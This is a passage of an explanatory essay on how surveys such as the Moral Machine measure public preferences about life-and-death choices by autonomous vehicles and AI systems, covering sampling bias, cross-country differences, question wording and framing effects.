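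But suppose the site attracts people who are unusually fond of cars, so that in every group, support for sparing the pedestrian is 15 points higher among adults in general than among the volunteers. The true figures are then 55, 75, 75 and 95 percent, and the national average is 75. The website has collected the same answers as before, so the weighted result is still 60, which is 15 points too low. Researchers could not tell from the data whether they were in this case or the first one.

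Awad and colleagues made a more detailed version of this correction for the United States. They sorted the American respondents who had completed the questionnaire into cells by age, sex, income and education, and compared them with census data containing 15 million records. Of the 300 possible cells, they dropped the 20 that had no respondents. Those 20 cells together held less than 4 percent of the people in the census data.

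Reweighting made little difference to any of the nine preferences except the one for pedestrians over passengers. The researchers say that the direction and order of the other effects stayed the same. So the result most relevant to conflicts between users and bystanders also depended most on who had visited the site. An effect this small is easy to shift, and there is independent evidence that it depends on the mix of respondents. In Frank and colleagues' first experiment, women's odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were about 0.6 times men's, and older participants were also less likely to do so.

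Worldwide, the researchers compared older with younger respondents, men with women, and people at opposite ends of the scales for education, income, politics and religion. Every group preferred pedestrians on average, which gives some reassurance about the direction of the overall preference. However, the researchers compared only one trait at a time, and they think their sample probably also over-represents some combinations of traits, such as young, non-religious men.

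They also call it a strong assumption that volunteers resemble the rest of their cell. As further support for their data, they point out that differences between countries on the site follow known cultural and economic differences. This is good evidence that the answers are not just noise, but weaker evidence that the averages are right, because self-selection could shift every country's answers by the same amount without changing the differences between countries.

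### Careless and playful answers

A site that spreads through gaming channels invites people to click without thinking or to see how many pensioners they can run over. These two habits affect the results differently. Someone who clicks at random spares each group half the time and so contributes an AMCE of zero. If a share $c$ of the answers are random, the measured effect is

$$\text{measured AMCE} = (1 - c) \times \text{AMCE among serious answers}.$$

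If 20 percent of clicks were random, a true effect of 0.125 for sparing pedestrians would appear as 0.10, and a true effect of 0.64 for saving more lives would appear as 0.51. Random clicking makes people seem more indifferent than they are, but it doesn't change the ranking of their preferences.

Awad and colleagues found that visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who looked only at the drawings. They suggest that some people misread the drawings and that the published effects may be too small, though the people who opened the descriptions may also have been more careful. Preferences were nearly the same in the first and thirteenth scenarios of a session, so boredom does not seem to have built up. They were also similar on phones and computers. Preferences stayed similar when the researchers kept only each visitor's first completed session, which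 excludes answers from people playing again or changing their choices after seeing their summary.

People who answer consistently as a joke are harder to rule out. If someone always saves the cat or always kills the criminal, their answers look like a real preference in the data, and they may well do this in their first session. Overall, visitors spared dogs more often than criminals. The transport researcher Noah Goodall cites this in Scientific American as an example of people endorsing something unethical, but some of them may have found it funny. Jokes probably don't explain the largest effects, such as the preference for saving more lives, because earlier surveys that didn't involve a game found the same preference. But a fairly small number of joke answers could make a difference to a preference of 55 to 45.

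Azim Shariff, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that nobody knows how choices in an online game carry over to actual behaviour. This matters less for learning what people think a car should do than for predicting how they would drive. In a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected to any use of the data in government. Awad and colleagues had already written that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive, because the samples might not be representative.

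### Similar questions for recruited samples

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put a simplified version of the dilemmas to 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Some participants had to choose between two policies, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. Paulo and colleagues report that 96.1 percent of this group preferred to save the children and 99.6 percent preferred to save more lives. The other participants could also choose equal treatment, and their answers led Bigman and Gray to challenge the use of a forced choice.

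The forced-choice results suggest that the Moral Machine's visitors were not unusual in preferring to save the young and the larger group, but they don't confirm how strong those preferences were. About 75 percent of choices on the website favoured the young and the larger group, but a visitor might have to choose between three passengers and two pedestrians, some of whom were breaking the law. Bigman and Gray's participants considered one feature at a time with nothing to weigh against it, so one would expect them to agree almost unanimously.

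Researchers still use the website's averages as a measure of human opinion. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave such dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, the systems behind chatbots. He calculated nine AMCEs for each and measured how far they were from the 2018 figures:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2},$$

where $m_i$ is the model's AMCE for feature $i$ and $h_i$ is the human one. Larger models were closer, with a tenfold increase in size reducing the distance by about 21 percent. Takemoto describes this as better alignment with human preferences, but the humans in question are the visitors to the website. The measure also counts a difference only by its size. A model that matched them on everything else but ignored age would be 0.49 away. One that favoured passengers by 0.10, where the visitors had favoured pedestrians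 by 0.10, would be only 0.20 away, even though it had reversed their preference between user and bystander.

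## How far answers differ between countries

Takemoto's benchmark treats the site's visitors as one worldwide group. A company choosing one default for every market would also want to know how much countries agree. Suppose 55 percent of people in one country and 80 percent in another would spare a pedestrian rather than a passenger. The preference has the same direction in both countries but differs in strength. If the first country's figure fell to 45 percent five years later, its answer would also be unstable over time.

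Knowing which option people prefer may be enough to set a default that only has to settle one question, such as whether to protect pedestrians or passengers. The strength of those preferences matters when considerations conflict, for example when a car can save either three elderly people or two children. How long a survey stays useful depends on how stable preferences are over time, and there is much less evidence about that.

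### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. They calculated the nine AMCEs for each one and converted them into z-scores,

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is a country's AMCE for a feature, $\mu$ is the average across countries and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A country with a z-score of 1 for age favours the young more than the average country does, by one standard deviation.

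A clustering program then started with every country as a group of its own. It repeatedly merged two groups, each time choosing the merger that added least to the variation within groups. The result was a family tree with three main branches:

- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
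- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

This procedure produces a tree from any data, so the tree alone doesn't show that the world divides into three moral blocs. The program also grouped related countries together without any information about geography or culture, which is more persuasive. For example, the Scandinavian countries form a branch within the Western cluster, and the Latin American countries form one within the Southern cluster.

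The clusters differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. The preferences for younger and for higher-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger ones for women and fit people. Only the preferences for people crossing legally and for pedestrians over passengers were about equally strong in all three clusters.

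The z-scores don't show how large these disagreements are. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.08 for age and 0.02 for staying on course, a gap of 0.02 on staying on course separates two countries as much as a gap of 0.08 on age. The clusters show which countries resemble each other, but not whether the differences are big enough to matter to a designer.

### Correlations with culture and institutions

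Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences with other facts about each country. Respondents in individualistic cultures, which emphasise the distinct value of each person, had a stronger preference for saving more lives. Those in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those in countries where women have better health and survival prospects favoured women more.

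In the result most relevant to bystanders, respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who cross the road illegally. How much protection a bystander loses by breaking a rule may therefore vary by country. Awad and colleagues suggest that these respondents are more tolerant because they are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. But these countries may also have fewer safe places to cross, which would make crossing illegally less of a fault.

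The researchers say they do not try to establish the causes, with good reason. Wealth, strong institutions, individualism and internet access tend to go together. The preferences also come from volunteers, and different kinds of people may volunteer in rich and poor countries. The researchers report that their results hold after controlling for several possible confounders, but such closely related influences are hard to separate with about 100 countries. Neighbouring countries, such as those in Latin America, also share languages and histories, so their results are not independent of each other.

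The correlations are also moderate, ranging from 0.29 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means that two rankings of countries match perfectly. Even the strongest accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the rankings. A correlation between countries also does not show that, within any one country, the more individualistic people are the ones who prefer to save more lives.

### What a score of zero means

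The Moral Machine website lets people click on a country and compare its preferences with the world average. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, explain how the project's portal calculates its scores for 117 ranked countries:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{country's AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}{\text{highest AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}.$$

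For saving more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. A score of zero marks the weakest preference among the ranked countries. Japanese respondents still spared the larger group in about 69 percent of choices (an AMCE of 0.374).

The table shows invented AMCEs for saving more lives from three surveys of the same three countries.

| Country | Survey A | Survey B | Survey C | Score in every survey |
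|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Highest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In survey B the countries are almost identical, with 79 to 80 percent of choices favouring the larger group. In survey C the lowest country favours the smaller group. The scores are the same in all three surveys, so they can't be used to tell which group a country favours or how strongly. A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the lowest and highest countries. It is not the typical country's score, although Ng and Kasneci call it the median. If five countries had AMCEs of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.60, the median country would score 0.10.

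A country's score can also change when none of its respondents change their answers, because the scale is defined by the most extreme scores. Ng and Kasneci found that the portal had probably left out Guernsey and Réunion, which had the two strongest preferences for the young. Including them shifts the age scores of the four countries in the study by up to 0.12. The extremes may well come from places with few respondents, since small samples vary more by chance.

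The raw values show much more agreement than the scores suggest. In all 130 countries, respondents favoured the larger group, the young and people of higher status. Mind Matters (2018) wrongly reported that Chinese and Japanese respondents tended to save older people over younger ones. They favoured the young too, but less strongly than respondents in most other countries.

Ng and Kasneci used the scores to test four language models in the role of robots that must decide whom to help first. They checked whether the models' choices put the United States, China, Japan and Mexico in the same order as the human preferences did. This use is reasonable because rescaling doesn't change the order of countries. The models often chose the larger group every time, which erased the differences between countries. The researchers regard this as a failure to respect cultural diversity.

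That judgement seems too harsh when the groups differ only in size. Respondents in all four countries favoured the larger group, so a robot that always helps it first follows the majority view in each country. It would be odd to copy Japan's weaker preference by helping the smaller group in about three of ten identical cases. That weaker preference matters when the groups also differ in another way, such as when the smaller group has greater need, because a smaller difference should then be enough to outweigh the numbers in Japan.

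### Could the preference for pedestrians reverse?

Ng and Kasneci checked the direction of preferences for number, age and status, but not for passengers against pedestrians. Similar averages in the three clusters don't show whether every country favours pedestrians, because an average can hide an unusual country. According to The Truth About Cars' *Global Survey Reveals Who We'd Prefer to Sacrifice* (2018), the cultural groupings seem to disappear on this question, and China stands far apart from every other country, with respondents leaning more towards protecting passengers. This ranking doesn't show whether they preferred passengers or just favoured pedestrians less strongly.

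The worldwide preference for sparing pedestrians is weak enough that an ordinary difference between countries could reverse it. Japan's AMCE for saving more lives is about 0.14 below the worldwide figure of 0.51, which still leaves a clear preference. A country 0.14 below the worldwide figure of 0.10 for sparing pedestrians would have an AMCE of −0.04, and 48 percent of its choices would favour the pedestrian. Countries may vary less on this feature than on the number of lives saved, but it is much less certain that they all favour the same side.

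Differences between countries are also hard to measure for the smallest samples. Visitors made about 17 decisions each, and roughly two in nine of those were choices between passengers and pedestrians with no crossing signal. A country with 101 respondents would supply about 380 such decisions, giving a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. That is as large as the gap between the worldwide result of 55 percent and an even split.

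Awad and colleagues collected these answers between June 2016 and December 2017, which is too short a period to show whether a country's preferences last. Ng and Kasneci expect the relative positions of countries to change only over generations, but this is an assumption about culture in general. Few people had much experience of self-driving cars in 2016 and 2017, and opinions about them could change faster than culture does.

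### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also had a section with classic trolley problems. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. In Switch, a man can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto one person. In Footbridge, he can save them by pushing a large person off a bridge to slow it down. In Loop, he can divert it to a side track that leads back to the five, and it stops only because it hits one person on the way.

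In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five, while in Footbridge it is the means of saving them and the man also uses physical force against the victim. Loop falls between the two. On average across countries, 81 percent of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, so the distinctions between the cases probably reflect something common in human psychology.

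Approval levels varied considerably between countries, however. The push in Footbridge had an average approval of 51 percent, but most participants approved of it in some countries and opposed it in others. People in different countries can therefore rank three actions the same way and still disagree about whether one of them is acceptable. That disagreement matters more than the shared ranking when choosing a default.

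Participants in the United States accepted sacrifices much more often than those in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues point out that studies comparing only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West, because acceptance in the United States was among the highest in Western countries and acceptance in China and Japan was among the lowest in Eastern ones. Acceptance also varied a great deal within Asia, where it was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China.

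The researchers were especially interested in relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships. Earlier research found that people trust someone less if that person endorses sacrifices in trolley problems. Losing a friend's trust matters more where friends are hard to replace, so people there might avoid expressing such views, or even holding them. Relational mobility did correlate with accepting the sacrifice, at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The correlations remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and economic output.

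The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only 23 of the countries had data on relational mobility, and a handful of Asian countries drove most of the effect. The finding about trust came from Western societies, where relational mobility is high. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that one could predict the opposite, because people who must compete for friends also have reason to appear trustworthy. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

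Approval of the push was much higher in this study than in many older surveys, in which most people disapproved. The difference may partly reflect a change in attitudes over time. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance in similar dilemmas has risen steadily over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990. The sample may also have contributed, because three quarters of the participants who described themselves were men and three quarters were under 32.

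### Ethical principles for other AI systems

Dilemmas about cars and trolleys are a narrow basis for judging what people in different countries want from AI. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States about AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Each participant made 11 choices, each between two systems. Each system had four principles, randomly selected from a list of eleven that included privacy, fairness, transparency and non-maleficence (avoiding harm).

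The researchers used a logit model, which gives each principle a weight. If the weights of a system's principles add up to $V$, the chance of choosing system A over system B is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}.$$

Overall, privacy had the largest weight, 0.226, and solidarity, the least popular principle, was the baseline with a weight of zero. If two systems differed only in that one promised privacy and the other solidarity, a modest majority of people, about 56 percent, would choose the one promising privacy. The table shows the weights of four principles in three of the countries.

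| Principle | Australia | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.372 | 0.229 | 0.076 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.361 | 0.196 | 0.039 |
| Transparency | 0.216 | 0.186 | 0.126 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.172 | 0.223 | 0.141 |

American participants were close to the overall average, except that they gave more weight to trust. The Chinese weights are lower for all four principles in the table, which may be because Chinese participants cared less about them, chose less consistently, or both. Inconsistent choices, for example by people who are tired or find the descriptions unclear, shrink the weights much as random clicks shrink an AMCE. Carroll and colleagues' statistical test confirmed that the countries differed, but could not distinguish between these explanations.

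Inconsistency alone would not change the order of the weights. Australians put privacy first, while Chinese participants put fairness and transparency above it, so their priorities may differ too. But the gap between fairness and privacy in China is small enough to be due to chance. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform and were on average about ten years younger than the Americans.

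The experiment does not show how people in these countries weigh a user against a bystander. Participants always imagined being the user, and non-maleficence was described as avoiding "any harm" without specifying who might suffer it. The principle mattered more to participants in the medical scenario, where they were the most obvious potential victims.

### German and American expectations

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Public Opinion on the Politics of AI Alignment*, compared quota samples of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. Participants rated how important four criteria were when they chose an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The study's preprint, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, reports these averages:

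| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

In both countries, all the average ratings are above the midpoint of 4. Americans gave higher ratings on average, though the difference for promoting social values disappears once the researchers account for other characteristics such as AI use and political views.

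Some of the remaining gap could come from response styles, the habits people have in using a scale. Americans may tend to choose more extreme numbers. If they held the same views as Germans but went one and a half times as far from the midpoint, a German average of 5.14 would correspond to an American 5.71, and a German 4.43 to an American 4.65. The gap would be large for criteria that people care about strongly and small for the others, much as in the table. If Americans instead added a point to every rating, the gaps would all be about the same size, which they are not. A tendency towards extreme numbers can't explain why Germans rated preventing harmful content above accuracy while Americans did the reverse.

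Another limitation of rating scales is that participants could call accuracy and harm prevention equally important without deciding what the AI should do when helping its user would endanger someone else.

The gap between the countries may also be temporary. The researchers collected the data in March 2024, when 27 percent of the German participants and 11 percent of the Americans never used AI. The gap was smaller among people who used AI more often, and the researchers warn that it could shrink as use spreads. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) describes a newer survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including Germany, the United States and China. That survey focuses on military AI and policing, so it can't show whether the earlier gap has closed.

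### Translation and internet access

Differences between countries can also come from translation. Carroll and colleagues had one translator put their questions into Chinese and German and another put them back into English, then revised whatever had changed. This procedure catches many errors, but the second translator may recognise a technical term and restore the original English even if ordinary readers would understand the translation differently. The German heading for non-maleficence means "no harm", while the Chinese one, *wu eyi*, is closer to "no malice", which doesn't exclude unintentional harm. The descriptions under the headings did mention unintentional harm, but the Chinese heading might have contributed to the very low Chinese weight for this principle.

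The Moral Machine used drawings, so it relied less on words. Awad and colleagues found essentially the same clusters when they analysed only the answers of people who had not opened the written descriptions. However, the site was not available in Indonesian or Urdu, so visitors from Indonesia and Pakistan had to use a language that many people in those countries cannot read. This probably skewed those samples towards the well educated.

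Unequal internet access can also make countries appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the population lives in cities, and 80 percent of city dwellers and 60 percent of villagers would save the larger group. The true figure is then 70 percent in both. If everyone is online in the first country but only city dwellers are online in the second, a website's results could show 70 percent in the first and 80 percent in the second.

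Countries can also seem more alike than they are if a site attracts young, educated city dwellers everywhere, and these people resemble each other across countries more than their compatriots do. Awad and colleagues reweighted only their American data to match the population, and they note that comparing countries would require doing the same for the other 129.

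## Three experiments that changed the question

The Moral Machine offered only two answers and no way to ask for equal treatment, a problem that even a perfectly representative sample of every country would not have fixed. Bigman and Gray suspected that this restriction explained several of the site's results better than a real wish for cars to discriminate did.

### Adding an option for equal treatment

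As planned in advance, the researchers excluded 647 people who failed an attention check. They then randomly assigned 1,129 American and British participants to a forced-choice group and 1,223 to a group that could also ask for equal treatment. Everyone answered eight questions, one for each feature of the Moral Machine except species. For the age question, the extra option was to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

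In the forced-choice group, 87.7 percent chose to save women rather than men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, including the one about passengers and pedestrians. On the remaining question, about numbers, the most common answer was still to save the larger group.

Participants were randomly assigned their options, so the two groups should have held similar views. If so, only about 2 percent of the forced-choice group wanted cars to favour either sex, and at least 85 percent preferred a car that ignores sex but still saved the women when they had to pick. These preferences are consistent, because people can have a leaning that they would follow in an emergency without wanting a manufacturer to build it into every car. But a forced choice can't distinguish them from people who do want it built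 in.

Equal treatment may have appealed to people only because the wording didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran another study, with 843 Americans, in which the equal-treatment option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law. Similarly, participants in the experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident. People may want machines to ignore personal features but still consider whether someone has done wrong.

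In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's choices depended only on the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other's also depended on features like people's age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9 percent of the votes.

Being a passenger or a pedestrian is also a feature of the situation rather than of the person, since the same person can be either at different times. So someone who rejects a car that discriminates by sex doesn't necessarily want users and bystanders treated alike. The separate question about passengers and pedestrians is better evidence that many people want them treated alike.

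### What "equally" tells the car to do

Awad and colleagues agreed that the measurement method affects the results, but objected to the wording of the new option. They pointed out that one could just as accurately describe it as a car that should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The less flattering wording in the study of 843 Americans had already lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

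They also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age by basing their choices on some other difference between the groups. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. That is correct, but people who want cars to ignore age may still save the child when the other differences seem unimportant to them. Enough of these choices would look like a wish for cars to favour the young.

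The sliders on the site let visitors ask for equality without any loaded words. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, and more than 99 percent of those who saw the page moved at least one. Their settings still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting for fitness, gender and staying on course was equality, as it was for passengers and pedestrians. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but most often set the slider to equality.

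Bigman later co-wrote *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), which found a different fault with the word "equally". The researchers pointed out that a car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs some way to decide after ignoring their sex. They gave 102 people a third option that named a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose this option 76 percent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was to choose at random and 61 percent when it was to alternate. The table compares the results for gender and age with those of the earlier studies.

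| Third option | Chose it for gender (percent) | Chose it for age (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the groups equally | 97.9 | 77.3 |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6 | 61.1 |
| Follow a named rule | 89.5 | 41.2 |

Support fell as the option became more explicit about how people would die, but the samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole decline. A large majority rejected gender discrimination under every wording, which settles that question fairly well. In both the slider results and Bigman and Gray's studies, few people wanted cars to favour the fit or the rich. The exchange doesn't settle the question of age, because the majority changed sides between studies.

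"Equally" is even harder to interpret for users and bystanders. An assistant that treats the tenant and the landlord equally must still either write the letter or not. If it does nothing, an honest tenant may lose the deposit, and in a case where a user threatens a stranger, the stranger is left in danger. A third option therefore has to be a specific action, such as asking the tenant for photographs before writing the letter.

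The answer could also be a threshold. In an experiment described in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants could tell the car to drive into a wall only if the pedestrians' risk of injury exceeded a level the participants chose. In the letter case, respondents could say how likely it must be that the tenant is lying before the assistant refuses. People seem able to answer questions about degrees of risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) used pictures of everyday traffic in a representative German survey and found participants willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

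### A repairman, a robot or the engineers

A survey designer also has to decide whose conduct people will judge. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, varied this in a trolley problem set in a mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall, killing them all. Diverting it to a side rail would kill one miner working there.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read about a repairman at the switch and another about an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". The other two read about the same robot and learned that the company's engineers had programmed it. One judged the robot, and the other judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train. Everyone said whether the action was permissible and whether the repairman, robot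 or engineers should take it.

| Who was judged | Permissible (percent) | Should do it (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

With about 250 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 8 percentage points. Permissibility fell 9 points from the repairman to the programmed robot, so the true drop could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

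Chen and Xie tested whether the four groups differed overall and found p-values of 0.034 for permissibility and 0.006 for "should". A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if all the groups held the same views, and researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant. The comparisons between pairs of groups are less decisive. For permissibility, comparing a group that read about engineers with one that did not gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.053. For "should", judgements of the engineers differed clearly from judgements of the robot described without its programmers (p = 0.001), but neither judgements of the engineers (p = 0.058) nor those of the programmed robot (p = 0.233) differed significantly from judgements of the repairman.

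Chen and Xie report ten different comparisons between pairs, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a significant one by luck. They do not report correcting for this. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and only the "should" comparison between the robot and the engineers would pass.

That is probably too harsh, because the two groups that read about engineers gave similar answers. If all the groups were the same size, about 62 percent of these two groups combined thought the action permissible, compared with 71 percent of the other participants. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Combining groups after seeing the results makes a finding look stronger than it is, but mentioning the engineers probably still reduces approval somewhat. Chen and Xie describe the judgements about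 programming as markedly more "deontological", meaning guided by rules and duties rather than outcomes. "Markedly" seems too strong, since more than 60 percent approved in every group.

Every repair robot has engineers, so it is odd that they matter here. Chen and Xie suggest that programming the robot turns a tragic exception into a rule for all future cases, which people may find harder to accept. Alternatively, people may object to leaving such a decision to a machine. In their written explanations, 12 percent of those judging the programmed robot mainly said that robots should not make life-or-death decisions, compared with 8 percent of those judging the robot alone. However, a language model sorted these explanations, and the researchers treat the results as tentative.

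If people object to standing rules, the question about the engineers is the relevant one for an assistant's default behavior, because its makers set that default in advance, with time to think. The comparison is imperfect because companies train chatbots on data instead of writing out each response, and Chen and Xie did not test whether people judge training more leniently than programming.

The exact question also matters. Of the 333 participants who called the action impermissible, 89 still thought it should happen. They may have thought that saving four lives mattered more than a prohibition that still applied, or they may have taken "permissible" to mean "within the rules". Either way, a designer can't treat "may the assistant do this?" and "should it?" as the same question.

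Results can differ again when people judge what a machine has already done. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) asked people to rate a crash that had killed either the passenger or one or more pedestrians. Whoever died, participants found the outcome more justifiable when a human driver had chosen it than when a self-driving car had. The gap shrank when the researchers called the car "Alina" and described it as having a mind. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blame robots more for failing to sacrifice one person to save four than for making the sacrifice, while the reverse is true for humans. A company could therefore learn whom the public would blame after an incident without learning what the public wants the assistant to do.

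### What people think the law requires

In Bert Huang's experiment, the owner of a driverless car is sitting in the back, with no steering wheel. The car's AI pilot, Charlie, swerves to avoid a falling tree and is now heading for two cyclists. The car can continue and seriously injure both, or swerve into a ditch and seriously injure the owner. Chen and Xie's participants had to guess the law on diverting trains, but Huang told his participants the law that applied to the car, which he varied at random.

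Charlie always chose the ditch. Participants first read that the law required cars to prioritise their passengers, required them to minimise casualties without favouring passengers, or did not cover such situations. They then judged whether Charlie's decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required. The 952 US adults came from a volunteer panel that roughly matched the census for age and gender, though 59 percent of those in the final analysis were women. Huang left out anyone who had attended law school or taken a course on AI.

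| What the law said | Prohibited (percent) | Permissible (percent) | Required (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4 | 53.1 | 30.6 |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1 | 45.9 | 45.0 |
| Nothing | 8.1 | 57.1 | 34.8 |

Changing the law from protecting passengers to minimising casualties raised the share who thought Charlie morally required to sacrifice its passenger by 14 points (give or take about 7) and lowered the share who thought the sacrifice prohibited by 7 points (give or take 5). The statistical evidence for these effects is stronger than for most of Chen and Xie's comparisons. Still, most people accepted the sacrifice even when it broke the law, with 84 percent considering it permissible or required.

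The effect might be smaller outside a survey, where people pay less attention to the law. Participants also answered a comprehension question about the law just before they judged Charlie, so some may have guessed what Huang was studying. But the scenario mentioned no penalties, and people might respond more strongly to a law they had lived with for years.

Huang doubts that the version without a law shows what people think when nothing influences them. In a future full of driverless cars, people would expect lawmakers to have considered such accidents, so they might take the lack of a law to mean that society accepts either choice. More participants did call the sacrifice merely "permissible" in this version than in the other two. Not mentioning the law at all would not help, because participants would then imagine a law of their own.

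The scenario also gives the AI a friendly name, which could have made people more lenient, as the results for "Alina" suggest. The name can't explain the differences between the groups, since all of them read about Charlie. Even with this name, only 11 percent of the 106 participants who thought the decision prohibited assigned some responsibility to Charlie, compared with 66 percent for the company that created it, 43 percent for lawmakers and 32 percent for the owner. Participants chose from a list, so their answers suggest that people readily think of a machine's makers once somebody mentions them.

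In a survey about assistants, respondents would have to guess whether the company owes its user confidentiality or has a legal duty to warn a stranger. Two people who disagree about what the assistant should do may disagree only about the law. A survey designer can check whether this is so by stating the actual law or by asking respondents what they think it is.

Huang also points out that the influence could form a loop. Suppose a government requires cars to minimise casualties because survey respondents favour this, and a later survey finds even more support. The law may have caused some of the increase, so the later survey would not be independent evidence that the government chose well. A company's published rules for its assistant might have a similar but weaker influence, though none of these experiments tested that.

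### Confusion or a morally relevant difference

A framing effect occurs when rewording a choice, without changing its content, changes people's answers. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, traces the term to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, so that 400 people die under the certain programme, most prefer the gamble.

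*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviews framing effects of this kind, which some have taken as a sign that moral judgements are unreliable. Giving different answers to the two wordings seems hard to defend, because saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die.

The three experiments on machines are more complicated. Bigman and Gray added a third option, so people could answer differently without being confused. Huang changed a fact that can matter morally. If the law protects passengers, for example, the owner may have relied on that protection when buying the car. Chen and Xie's experiment is a borderline case, because mentioning the engineers adds little new information but draws attention to a different decision, made in advance for many cases. Awad and colleagues identified the clearest framing effect, since "treat equally"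 and "kill indiscriminately" can describe the same policy.

One way to tell confusion from a relevant difference is to show people both wordings and ask whether they stand by different answers. Someone might well say that programming a sacrifice is worse than making one in an emergency, but hardly anyone would say that 400 deaths among 600 people are worse than 200 survivors. The test is imperfect, because people who see both versions may change an answer just to look consistent.

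All three experiments compared different groups of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons alone can't accurately show how widespread framing effects are. The 9-point drop in Chen and Xie's experiment could mean that mentioning the engineers turns 9 people in 100 against the sacrifice. The drop would be the same if mentioning them turned 30 against it and 21 in favour, but then the wording would affect more than half of people.

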